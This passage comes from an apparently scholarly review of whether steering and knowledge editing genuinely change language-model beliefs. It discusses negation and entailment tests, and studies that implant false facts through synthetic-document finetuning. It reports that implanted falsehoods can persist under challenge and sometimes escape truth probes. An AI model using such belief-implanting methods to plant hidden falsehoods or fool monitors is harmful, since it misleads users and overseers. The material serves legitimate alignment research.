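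If steering made the model accept the claim, its answer should change from blue to red when the rule changes. If steering only pushed the model toward "blue" or toward the first colour mentioned, the answer would be wrong in one of the two runs. The test also avoids yes/no questions and negation, so a bias toward "yes" or a misread "not" can't explain the result. The model would need to apply both versions of the rule correctly to guests whose languages it already knows, such as Bette Davis. As with rewordings, the rule should preferably describe the language without naming it, so that a link between "Darrieux" and "English" is less likely to be enough to produce the right answers.

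### Do ordinary steering vectors work the same way?

Shih and colleagues compared their edit with Function Vectors, a common kind of steering vector. An experimenter builds one by finding the few attention heads that contribute most to a task and averaging their outputs over many examples.

In the quaternion version of the walk, a vector of this kind produced the intended next bit on 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the edit. But its change to the activation was 2.2 times as large as the edit's and in a rather different direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.25. Only 6% to 13% of the change's squared length lay inside the 16-dimensional subspace. Two interventions can therefore have similar effects on the answer while changing the activations very differently.

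The vector might still have worked through the same stored bit. It is 2.2 times as long as the edit and has a cosine of 0.25 with it, so its component along the edit is roughly half as long as the edit itself (2.2 × 0.25 = 0.55). Shih and colleagues also found that a single direction was enough to change the bit in this version of the task, so the rest of the vector may contribute little. For the ordinary vector, they report only how often it produced the intended bit. Running a move-swap with it would help to settle the question, as would separately applying its parts inside and outside the subspace.

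They then had Qwen2.5-7B put verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt had ten worked examples, with the answers shuffled so that they no longer demonstrated the task. The researchers tried to restore the right behaviour by changing the activation at the last token. For comparison, they used the activations the model reached on its own when the examples were correct.

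The reference intervention replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. This made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table shows the effects of other changes, made at a single layer, as a share of this reference effect.

| Change at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
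| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Vector for a different task, same length as the usual vector | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length as the usual vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The steering vectors worked, but inserting the activation that the model normally has at that point had almost no effect, so the vectors did not work by recreating it. They were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the size of that difference, they had almost no effect. In Qwen, a vector for another task worked at least as well as the one for the past tense.

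The researchers also ran a test similar to the swapped answer keys described earlier, assigning the correct answer first to one arbitrary label and then to another. In both models, the part of steering's effect that depended on the assignment was slightly in the wrong direction. In Qwen, a part more than three times as large was tied to one label regardless of the assignment. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignments 93% of the time and Llama 70%, so failure to understand the labels doesn't alone explain either result.

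These results don't show that steering vectors in general fail to change the information a model uses. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer for each model, because steering worked well there, and steered only at the last token. If the information about the task was at other tokens, as it may have been, we can learn little from the small natural difference at the last one. The tasks, such as forming past tenses and translating, also don't involve a claim that the model could accept or reject.

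These results are a reason to report the size of a steering vector alongside its effect. Schouten and colleagues limited each steering vector to the length of the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, and Marks and Tegmark set a similar limit. By this measure, their interventions were much smaller than those in the Function Vectors paper. But Schouten and colleagues added the vector at seven consecutive layers, and these additions accumulate in the residual stream.

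### Steering a model's judgement of its own answer

Schouten and colleagues left open whether steering a judgement changes what the model goes on to write. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested this for judgements about the model's own answers. They asked models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City, and kept the wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong. A model might answer "Hillary Clinton", for instance, but give a different birthplace when asked separately where she was born. They then put the wrong answer back into the conversation and let the model continue, to see whether it would retract the answer. On questions like this one, Llama-3.1-8B retracted only 26% of its wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B 11% and Olmo2-7B 13%.

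The steering vector was a difference of means between correct and incorrect answers to unrelated trivia and science questions, so it was built without examples of retractions. Yang and Jia applied it only at the last token of the answer. Steering toward "incorrect" made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers, and steering toward "correct" nearly eliminated retractions.

Part of this effect came from whether the model kept writing after the name. Without steering, Llama stopped there in 74% of cases, which left no room for a retraction. Steering toward "incorrect" cut this rate to 0.2%, and steering toward "correct" raised it to 99%. To remove this influence, the researchers added "is" after the name so that the model had to continue. The table gives Llama's results with the added word.

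| Steering | Wrong answers retracted | Share of retractions that concerned wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 83% |
| Toward "incorrect" | 97% | 50% |
| Toward "correct" | 32% | 98% |

The researchers steered the name and left "is" and everything after it alone, so a push on the next word can't explain these results. When a transformer attends to an earlier token, it collects a value vector computed from that token's activation. Yang and Jia copied only the value vectors at the last token of the name from a steered run into an unsteered one, and the model retracted 98% of its wrong answers. Copying the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, gave only 59%, close to the unsteered figure. On questions about celebrities' parents, copying the value vectors had less effect than full steering, with 56% of wrong answers retracted instead of 82%.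 Steering the name therefore affected the later words mostly by changing the information about the answer that they received from it.

The vector also worked when the wording changed. The researchers finetuned Llama to follow each name with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". The vector from the original model still controlled which phrase the finetuned model chose, and steering toward "incorrect" made it retract every wrong answer. When the researchers steered Llama at the point where it had made a mistake in an arithmetic word problem, it went back and reached the right solution in 20% of cases.

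This is better evidence of later use than a changed TRUE or FALSE label, since nobody asked the model for a verdict. But half of the retractions under steering toward "incorrect" concerned right answers. This could happen if the vector means "this answer is wrong", or if it makes the model disown whatever it has just said. After retracting the name of a politician who really was born in New York City, a model that had changed its view of the facts should give a different birthplace, while a model that was only disowning its answer could still say New York City.

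### When the conclusion comes first

A steered model may also settle on a conclusion first and then find premises for it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied this in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to reason in writing before answering questions such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible. A probe could often predict the final answer from the activations just before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most of the tasks. The researchers computed a steering vector from the difference between activations that preceded "yes" answers and those that preceded "no" answers. They randomised the option letters so that the vector would not encode them, then added the vector at every token the model wrote.

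Steering often reversed correct answers. Sometimes the model invented a premise to fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times it stated only true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues used a language model to check whether each steered reply contained a false premise and whether its answer followed from its premises. The share of replies that had both faults generally rose with steering strength. The "yes" vector reversed more answers than random vectors of the same length, which reversed up to about half at high strengths, as we would expect from a model reduced to guessing.

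The invented premises are a problem for any test that checks only for coherence. Suppose a steered model says that Darrieux's mother tongue was English and adds that her parents spoke English at home. The two statements are consistent, but the model may have made up the second to support an answer it was already going to give. Steering the premise alone, as Schouten et al. and Shih et al. did, avoids this problem. Results are easier to interpret when the model states true premises and then gives an answer they don't support, which suggests that steering changed the answer without changing the model's account of the facts.

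## Do models accept the consequences of facts implanted in them?

Models often accept the consequences of an implanted fact if researchers finetune them on thousands of varied documents about it. They accept them much less often after a weight edit that targets single sentences. However, a model that has only read the fact in its prompt draws the consequences about as readily as a finetuned one. Some edited models reason correctly from a new fact and then deny that fact.

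### The first joint test

In 2021, Hase and colleagues tested rewordings, entailed claims and contrapositives before and after editing. Their entailment test used LeapOfThought, which pairs claims such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". The two scores mentioned earlier come from these pairs: 85.6% for getting the second claim right after accepting the first, and 16.5% for rejecting the first after getting the second wrong.

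One more of their figures lets us reconstruct roughly what happened. When the models wrongly rejected the first claim, they still got the second right 58.3% of the time. For all three percentages to hold, 1,000 pairs must divide about like this:

| | Second claim right | Second claim wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First claim accepted | 801 | 135 | 936 |
| First claim rejected | 37 | 27 | 64 |

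In 135 pairs, a model contradicted itself by accepting the first claim and getting the second wrong. Both scores count these contradictions, but they make up 14% of the 936 pairs in the top row and 83% of the 162 pairs with a wrong second answer. The entailment score alone therefore makes the models look coherent, even though most of their mistakes about consequences contradict something they accept. The contrapositive score can also mislead. It would be 6.4% if the two answers were unrelated, because the models rejected the first claim in 6.4% of all pairs. The actual score of 16.5% is therefore evidence of a weak link between the answers.

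Models could reach even the 85.6% without any inference, since a model could have learned separately that vipers have brains. Changing the first claim and then checking the second is more informative. Hase and colleagues did this for claims that the models had wrongly rejected. Correcting them by ordinary gradient descent raised accuracy on the entailed claims from 58.3% to 72.5%, and a network trained to predict the necessary weight changes raised it to 75.5%. Both figures are below the 85.6% for claims the models already accepted, though the corrected claims may have been harder. After ten corrections in a row, accuracy was 61.3% with gradient descent and about 50% with the trained network. Rewarding that network for getting entailed claims right did not improve it.

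Some of the changes may have been accidental. The researchers also reversed a model's verdict on each claim and recorded which other verdicts changed. In LeapOfThought, each reversal changed an average of about 1,120 of the other 8,641 verdicts (13%). The researchers could see no reason why particular claims were connected. An experimenter who sees the answer about q change after an edit to p should therefore also check how often answers about unrelated claims change.

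### Six kinds of consequence

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) sorts the consequences of an edit into six categories. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, covers about 5,000 edits. The examples below apply these categories to Danielle Darrieux.

| What the benchmark tests | Example |
|---|---|
| Rules built into the relation | If an edit gives Darrieux a new brother, she is his sister |
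| The new fact combined with a fact about its object | If her mother tongue was English, it was a Germanic language |
| The new fact reached through another subject | The star of *The Earrings of Madame de…* had English as her mother tongue |
| The subject under another name | The answer is the same when the question uses her nickname |
| Earlier answers that remain true | If an edit adds a brother, she keeps the siblings she had |
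| Other facts about the subject | She is still an actress |

The last two rows test for changes that should not happen, so a model can't pass the whole benchmark by giving the new answer everywhere. The editing methods of the time often failed, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

### Twenty-four false facts in a large model

Slocum and colleagues tested models on realistic tasks instead of short questions. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time, and compared three methods: prompting, weight editing and finetuning on synthetic documents. For prompting, another language model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and they kept the best one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit and split each fact's description into single-sentence edits.

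One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Three tests looked for its consequences:

- In a downstream task, the model had to do a job to which the fact was relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven.
- A question about causal implications left the fact out but concerned something it would affect, such as heat safety rules in commercial bakeries.
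- A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation from guessed quantities. Here the model estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out.

Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one better. The researchers excluded ambiguous replies from the scores.

Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use the false facts in all three tests, except for the least plausible facts in the downstream tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one detail without the rest, and editing more phrasings of each claim did not consistently help. This was partly because AlphaEdit links a subject to an object, and a detailed story is hard to split into such pairs. With short sentences, the model couldn't connect the details, while long sentences tied the edit to the surrounding words instead of the subject. AlphaEdit might do better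 with a simple fact such as someone's mother tongue.

The variety of the documents mattered much more for consequences than for direct questions. When the researchers replaced the documents with 40,000 paraphrases of one description, the model still gave the false answer when asked directly, but it did much worse on the consequences. They would have missed this difference if they had asked only direct questions.

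It is less clear that the models inferred the consequences, because they could have recalled them from the documents. The description the documents were based on includes some implications of the false fact, and the varied documents probably mention many more. Testing only consequences that appear nowhere in the documents would separate recall from inference.

A judge could also mistake mentioning the fact for using it. Finetuning made models bring up the implanted fact where it wasn't needed. One model learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. It then brought up Relyvrio when asked how regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases in general. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data and starting each synthetic document with a fixed marker reduced such mentions but didn't eliminate them.

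One implanted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. In one of the published Fermi estimates, the researchers asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The finetuned model cited the discovery as a reason for the programmes' growth and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which never mentioned it. The claim evidently had little effect on the prompted model's estimate. The finetuned model's higher figure might reflect the claim or just different guesses about enrolment. Comparing many estimates with those of the unedited model would help to show which.

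### Challenge and debate

A model can reason from a claim in its prompt without accepting it, so Slocum and colleagues also challenged the models on the implanted facts. They told the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to criticise text containing the false fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against it over four turns.

Models often stopped asserting facts given in prompts but mostly kept asserting those learned through finetuning. One false fact was that Kansas voters had narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, when 59% had voted against it. After a warning about false training, the prompted model and the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the true result, while the finetuned model repeated the false one.

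The Kansas debate was an easier test than it sounds. The opposing model argued that a margin of 52% to 48% was too narrow to have immediate legal effects. But a narrow majority can still pass an amendment, so there was no contradiction, and the finetuned model was right to reject the argument whatever it believed. In another test, researchers confronted the finetuned models with real facts that conflicted with the implanted ones. The models still kept defending the implanted facts, often by saying vaguely that the matter was nuanced.

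The edited models were much less resistant when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But the unedited model moved toward the falsehood by a similar amount, for most kinds of fact, when the search returned a detailed account of the false version. Implanted beliefs were therefore about as vulnerable to such evidence as the model's original ones, so this vulnerability does not by itself show that they were shallow.

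The researchers used two controls to check whether the finetuned models were only pretending to believe the implanted facts. A model told to pretend that a fact was true did well on direct questions but abandoned the fact when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it also gave the false answer much less often than the finetuned model did for facts of middling plausibility. Both results are evidence against the finetuned model merely pretending to believe those facts.

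The documents were all in English, but questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean produced the false answers just as often, so a link between particular English words can't explain the result. When Qwen3-32B wrote up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering, it changed its answer in at most 10% of cases.

The results depended heavily on how plausible the fact was to begin with. The table summarises them for finetuning. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained linear probes on all but one subject at a time to look for any direction that separated false statements from true ones, including implanted ones.

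| Kind of false fact | Example | Survives criticism of a text | Probe fails to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries | Usually | All |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the breakaway LIV tour in 2022 | Usually | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | None |
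| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | None |

The first row is the least impressive result, because the unedited model already leaned toward many of those claims. More generally, the probability the unedited model assigned to the false answer predicted how well finetuning would work, explaining nearly 60% of the variation on most measures. A detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean disbelief, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary text, and the probe may have detected those words.

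### A law that the model uses and denies

The model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, the model correctly called the law false.

This would have looked like a successful change of belief in a test with only the physics problems, and like a failure in one with only the criticism. The request to criticise may have influenced the answer by indicating that the text contained a mistake. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the Kansas model received the same kind of request and still upheld the false result, quibbling instead about whether a court had blocked a resulting abortion ban. It seems more likely that the gravity model retained both laws and used one or the other depending on the task.

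*How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs that are easy to check. The gravity model fits this description well. Finetuning changed much more than one stock reply, but the model's answers were not coherent enough to count as a revised belief.

### Which consequences should follow?

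Even a perfectly coherent model might not know what to conclude from an inverse cube law of gravity, because the law alone doesn't determine, for example, whether the length of the year changes. If the Sun's pull on the Earth stays as strong as it is now, the Earth's year stays the same. But a planet's orbital period would grow with the square of its distance from the Sun rather than the distance to the power of 1.5, so a year on Mars would last 2.32 Earth years, not 1.88. If objects on the Earth's surface keep their present weight instead, the Sun's pull on the Earth becomes about 23,500 times weaker, and the Earth leaves its orbit.

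Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in general terms in *EVEDIT*. They use the term "deduction anchor" for the existing knowledge that an edit leaves in place. The edit's proper consequences are whatever follows from the new fact and the anchor together. In the gravity example, the anchor could include either the Sun's present pull on the Earth or the present weight of objects, but not both.

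They argue that most work on editing chooses its anchor badly without noticing. To see how, suppose a model holds two beliefs about Darrieux, invented for this example:

1. Her parents spoke only French to her.
2. A child's mother tongue is always the language that its parents speak to it.

An edit now makes her mother tongue English. With an empty anchor, almost nothing follows from the edit except rewordings of it. Even the conclusion that her mother tongue was Germanic needs the extra fact that English is a Germanic language. The opposite choice is to keep every belief that the edit doesn't contradict directly. Both numbered beliefs then stay, because neither contradicts the edit by itself. But together they imply that her mother tongue was French, which contradicts the edit, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Liu, Yu and colleagues call this knowledge explosion,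 and say that RippleEdits implicitly makes the choice that leads to it.

A coherent model would have to give up one of the two beliefs, but the edit doesn't determine which. Asking the edited model what language her parents spoke to her is therefore a bad test, because either answer could be coherent. The proposed remedy is to describe an event that explains the new fact. For example, if a newly found diary shows that an English nanny raised her, the model can keep the first belief and drop the second.

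To measure the effect of an unexplained edit, the researchers told models that one city was near another in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The models became less confident of their top answer, and models that reasoned better lost more confidence. The researchers treat this as lost knowledge, but lower confidence could be the right response. A sensible reader who learned that Paris was near Tokyo should become less sure what country Paris is in.

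Their benchmark has five questions for each edit, including one whose answer the event does not determine, so the correct reply is "I don't know". That question catches a model that accepts any consequence that sounds plausible, and other tests could include one like it.

### Measuring consequences and their negations

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* combines the entailment and negation tests by testing both the expected consequences of a false fact and the negations of those consequences. It finetunes Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on synthetic documents about three obviously false facts, then uses a difference-of-means probe to estimate how strongly the model represents each statement as true. The table gives the average change in the probe's reading, which ranges from 0 to 1.

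| False fact and model | Fact itself | Consequences | Negated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong baking advice, 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Wrong baking advice, 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet, 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| New dwarf planet, 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics varies by place, 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics varies by place, 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

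In both models, the probe's readings rose for the consequences of the claim about mathematics and fell for the negations of those consequences, as we would expect if the models had accepted the claim. In the 8B model, the probe's reading for the baking advice rose a lot, but its readings for the consequences of that advice hardly changed, as we would expect if the training had changed only that one claim.

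The results for the dwarf planet are harder to interpret. One supposed consequence of its discovery was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. Finding one more dwarf planet hardly makes that more likely, so a model that accepted the discovery could reasonably keep the same estimate. The probe also rated the claim about the planet at 0.94 in the 3B model and 0.85 in the 8B model before any training, which left little room for the rating to rise.

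Each group has only 20 statements, and the probe measures the models' activations, not their answers. Training on the false facts also made ordinary true and false statements harder to separate. In the 8B model, the gap between the average probe readings for true and false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. This general loss of separation could explain some of the changes in the table, although the readings for unrelated statements stayed fairly stable in the larger model.

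### Asserting a fact and then denying it

An edited model can contradict the new fact within a single reply. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to say that cricket came from Australia instead of England. After an edit with AdaLoRA, an efficient form of finetuning, the model said that Australians had created cricket and then that the game was actually English. After an edit with another method, CaKE, it combined the two answers, calling the inventor "Australia's neighbor, England".

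The researchers count a reply as self-refuting if it asserts the new fact, explicitly denies it, and ends with some other answer. A language model scores the replies. In some prompts, the researchers ask the question directly. In others, they offer the old and new answers as options and ask the model to write something about the subject, which brings up what it learned before the new fact was implanted.

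They also asked questions that require a second step, such as "What is the capital of the country where cricket began?" The table gives results for two-step questions from MQuAKE, which pairs edits with such questions. "Denied" is the percentage of edits for which the model refuted itself at least once, counting only edits where it asserted the new fact when asked directly.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, two-step accuracy | Llama, denied | Qwen2.5 7B, two-step accuracy | Qwen, denied |
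|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 10.3 | 24.2 | 31.3 | 29.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.0 | 29.4 | 31.3 | 30.8 |
| AdaLoRA | 19.8 | 47.3 | 9.0 | 29.2 |
| CaKE | 69.3 | 14.3 | 87.8 | 28.6 |
| CODE without a story | 14.8 | 22.7 | 62.0 | 54.4 |
| CODE | 67.0 | 6.5 | 75.3 | 5.8 |

CODE, the researchers' own method, gives one copy of the model a story that explains the change, such as the discovery of documents that describe cricket in Australia in the 1790s. A second copy then learns to answer as the first one does, without seeing the story.

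The results for Qwen show the risk of testing only consequences. After CaKE edits, it answered 87.8% of the two-step questions correctly but denied more than a quarter of the facts. When the researchers removed the story from CODE, Qwen still answered 62.0% of the questions correctly but denied more than half of the facts. It could evidently use a new fact to work out an answer and still reject that fact when it had room for a longer response. CaKE trains on multi-step examples, so the 87.8% may partly reflect practice with such questions.

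Both measures are lenient. A two-step answer counts as right if the model succeeds on any one of three wordings, and an edit counts as denied if the model refutes itself in one reply to any of several prompts. The prompts that offer the old answer also contain an invitation to reconsider. On direct questions alone, Llama's denial rates ranged from 4.1% to 29.3%.

Li and colleagues think any edit that inserts a fact without a reason will have this problem. Their main evidence comes from an experiment in which they made unedited models begin their replies with the new answer and then continue freely. Qwen contradicted the forced answer for 95.6% of the facts, but for only 6.6% when the prompt included a story explaining the change.

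However, an unedited model has no reason to believe a false answer that someone else inserted into its reply, so it is right to retract it. The 95.6% is more useful as a baseline for interventions that control only the first words of a reply. The denial rates for MEMIT and AlphaEdit are much lower, at around 30%, which suggests that those edits changed something beyond the first words. The comparison is rough because the baseline includes every fact, while the rates for edited models include only facts that they had asserted. The 6.6% doesn't demonstrate belief either, since the story was in the prompt.

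A story learned in training is harder for a model to dismiss, and it makes the test fairer by establishing which consequences should follow. When Li and colleagues asked the CODE models why the new facts were true, the models gave the intended explanation for 66% to 87% of the invented facts. But *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) found that this kind of training occasionally makes a model use the new knowledge where it doesn't apply.

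## What do a pass and a fail on these tests establish?

A pass makes it unlikely that the intervention only made the model more likely to produce a particular word or answer "yes". But a model that was only supposing the claim, or playing a character who believes it, could also pass. A fail is often weaker evidence than a pass, because many models would fail some of these questions even about facts they learned in ordinary training.

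In the sense used so far, a model has revised a belief if its answers to all the relevant questions change coherently. Experimenters can ask only a few of those questions, so they have to infer how the model would answer the rest. A test result supports one explanation of the model's answers over another to the extent that the first would produce that result more often.

In an invented example, a model with a changed belief answers the negated question correctly only 40% of the time, because it handles "not" badly, and a model with an answer bias does so 5% of the time. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, a correct answer raises the probability of a changed belief to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%, while a wrong answer raises the probability of a bias only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. A model that was only supposing that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English would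 also answer correctly 40% of the time, so neither answer would help distinguish supposition from belief.

### Failing without an answer bias

A model may fail because it was already incoherent. Hase and colleagues (2024) measured how far a model's probabilities in their artificial world departed from basic rules of logic, where 0 means no departure. For the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1, the error was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 after. Someone who tested only the edited model could have blamed the edit for an error that was almost all there before. The edit did make the model somewhat less coherent on statements that a sentence is "true" or "false", where the error rose from 0.40 to 0.52.

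A model may also fail because it lacks the inference that the test relies on. Some edits in the same experiment should have changed a second fact, as when a new place of education makes a different occupation more likely. The edited model gave the right new answer in 1% of these cases, although it had got 97% of the second facts right before editing. But the training text stated people's occupations directly, so the model could have memorised them without learning that they depend on education. A better baseline would test the inference itself, for example by telling the unedited model where an invented person studied and asking for that person's likely occupation.

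Hase and colleagues suggest that a model may also fail because it imitates the many different writers of its training text instead of holding one set of beliefs. An edit comes with no context, so it is unclear which of these imitated writers' views it changes. A paraphrase could then lead the model to imitate a writer whose view the edit did not change, and the model would fail the paraphrase test even though the edit had worked for the original wording.

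### Steering too hard

Strong steering can produce activations that the later layers never encountered in training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that normal activations lie near a limited region, called a manifold, and that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further steering moves it from that region. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers some support for this. On questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, steering in a straight line produced outputs far from the model's natural ones, while steering along the curve of its normal activations kept them closer.

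A model that has left its normal range might say "yes" to both p and not-p without having a specific bias toward "yes". The experimenter can check for this by repeating the test at several steering strengths. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) varied the steering strength for seven styles of questioning. Stronger steering brought the text closer to the intended style, but fluency and formatting eventually got worse, so the paper plots the low-scoring points separately.

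However, checking fluency is not enough. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that steering Qwen2.5-7B made its replies less coherent in a way that losses of knowledge or fluency did not predict. Coherence also declined sooner when steering amplified a personality trait than when it suppressed one. A negation test therefore needs its own check, such as the negated control questions about Bette Davis.

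The sweep below uses invented numbers. The last column gives accuracy on those control questions.

| Strength α | "Yes" to p | "Yes" to not-p | Common shift | Opposed shift | Controls correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.85 | | | 95% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 1.66 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 3.35 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 2.33 | 2.07 | 52% |

At α = 4 the model fails, but it also gets about half of the control questions wrong, so its answers about Darrieux are weak evidence. At α = 2 it still handles negation and passes. An experimenter who tried only α = 4 would see only the fail and might conclude that the vector favours "yes". An answer bias would be a much better explanation if the common shift were already the larger one at α = 1, where the model still answered the control questions correctly.

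A sweep over steering strengths also gives the experimenter several chances to find a pass, so it is safer to choose the strength using the control questions alone, before looking at the answers about p.

### Supposing and playing a role

People can reason from a claim without believing it. *Are language models rational?* distinguishes belief from imagining on the grounds that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, while there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. Someone who supposes that Darrieux's mother tongue was English will reject the claim's negation, accept paraphrases of it and draw its consequences, so the three tests cannot separate supposition from belief.

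Reading the model's activations may not separate them either. Slocum and colleagues applied an ordinary truth probe to models that had only read a false claim in their prompt. For most kinds of fact, the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, just as it did for finetuned models. Yet the prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged.

Role-play can also change both a model's answers and its activations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B ready-made conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. After this conversation, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99.0% to 95.0% on general facts.

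The model's activations changed in the same way. The researchers fitted a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers, partly using examples where the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for wrong answers, so that the direction would not merely track the expected reply. The two kinds of answer swapped sides along this direction for questions about chakras but mostly stayed in place for general facts. When two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the activations flipped each time the model switched sides. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, perhaps because the pretence was explicit.

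Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs in any deeper way. They tested only a few conversations, and they measured the activations after the answer had been given, so it is unclear whether the model used this direction to choose its answers. The pattern is still a problem for steering tests, because a successful revision of belief should also be confined to one topic and leave general facts intact.

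Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering changes a model's prior odds on a hidden concept. Their account doesn't rule out role-play, and most of the concepts they tested were personas. Steering toward p might likewise raise the odds that the model answers as someone who thinks Darrieux grew up speaking English. They would call this a change of belief, but the belief would be about which character to play.

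### Consequences supplied one at a time

An intervention can also supply each consequence separately, as finetuning documents do when they state what a fact implies. Keeping the tested consequences out of the documents is hard, because a document can imply a consequence without using any of the expected words.

A stricter method is to invent the consequence after the intervention. For example, the experimenter could pick the colours in the festival's badge rule at random at test time, so that neither the training documents nor a steering vector could contain the answer. A model guessing between two colours would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten such rules right. This method rules out answers supplied in advance, but a model that was merely supposing the claim could still apply all ten rules.

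### Direct challenge and use without a reminder

Challenging the model, as Slocum and colleagues did, is a better way to detect supposition, because someone who is only supposing a claim should drop it when asked what they really think.

But a model can give way for other reasons. A person has good reason to doubt a belief after hearing from a credible source that someone planted it. The model may also be playing the role of a critic. When Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model seemed to criticise its earlier behaviour, the activations moved part of the way back toward the factual answers. A useful control would challenge the model equally hard about Davis's mother tongue. If the model abandons that fact just as readily, the challenge mostly measures how easily it gives in.

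When a model uses p in a task that never mentions p, it is harder to explain this by saying that the model is only supposing p. For example, a model might plan the film festival in a new conversation and leave out Darrieux's interpreter, even though nobody has asked it to suppose anything about her language. The model could still be playing a persistent role, but it would have to take on that role without any cue from the conversation.

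This test works well for fact editing, but it is much harder to run on a steering vector that acts only on the words expressing p, because a task that never mentions p contains no such words. The experimenter could steer the claim first and set the task later in the same conversation, but a supposition or role might last that long too. The experimenter could leave the vector on throughout only if it were specific to p, and a general truth direction is not. Steering a single sentence can therefore give evidence of a temporary change at most.

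The model's activations also provide some evidence about supposition. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features, to examine one of the probes that could still distinguish implanted falsehoods from genuine facts. Some of the features that counted against a claim being genuine respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent implanted facts somewhat like hypotheticals. However, the wording of the synthetic documents could also explain this result.

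### Asserting without believing

A steered model's "yes" could be closer to reading a sentence aloud than to asserting it. Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, illustrates the difference. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, and the second half of this sentence denies that belief. The oddness disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half from a worksheet.

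In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 unsteered models recognise the difference. For 200 claims, the models had to judge whether a speaker called Robin made sense. Overall, they accepted such sentences more often than outright contradictions but less often than ordinary sentences, as people do. When Robin was reading the claim aloud, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and 40 without it. The same change raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

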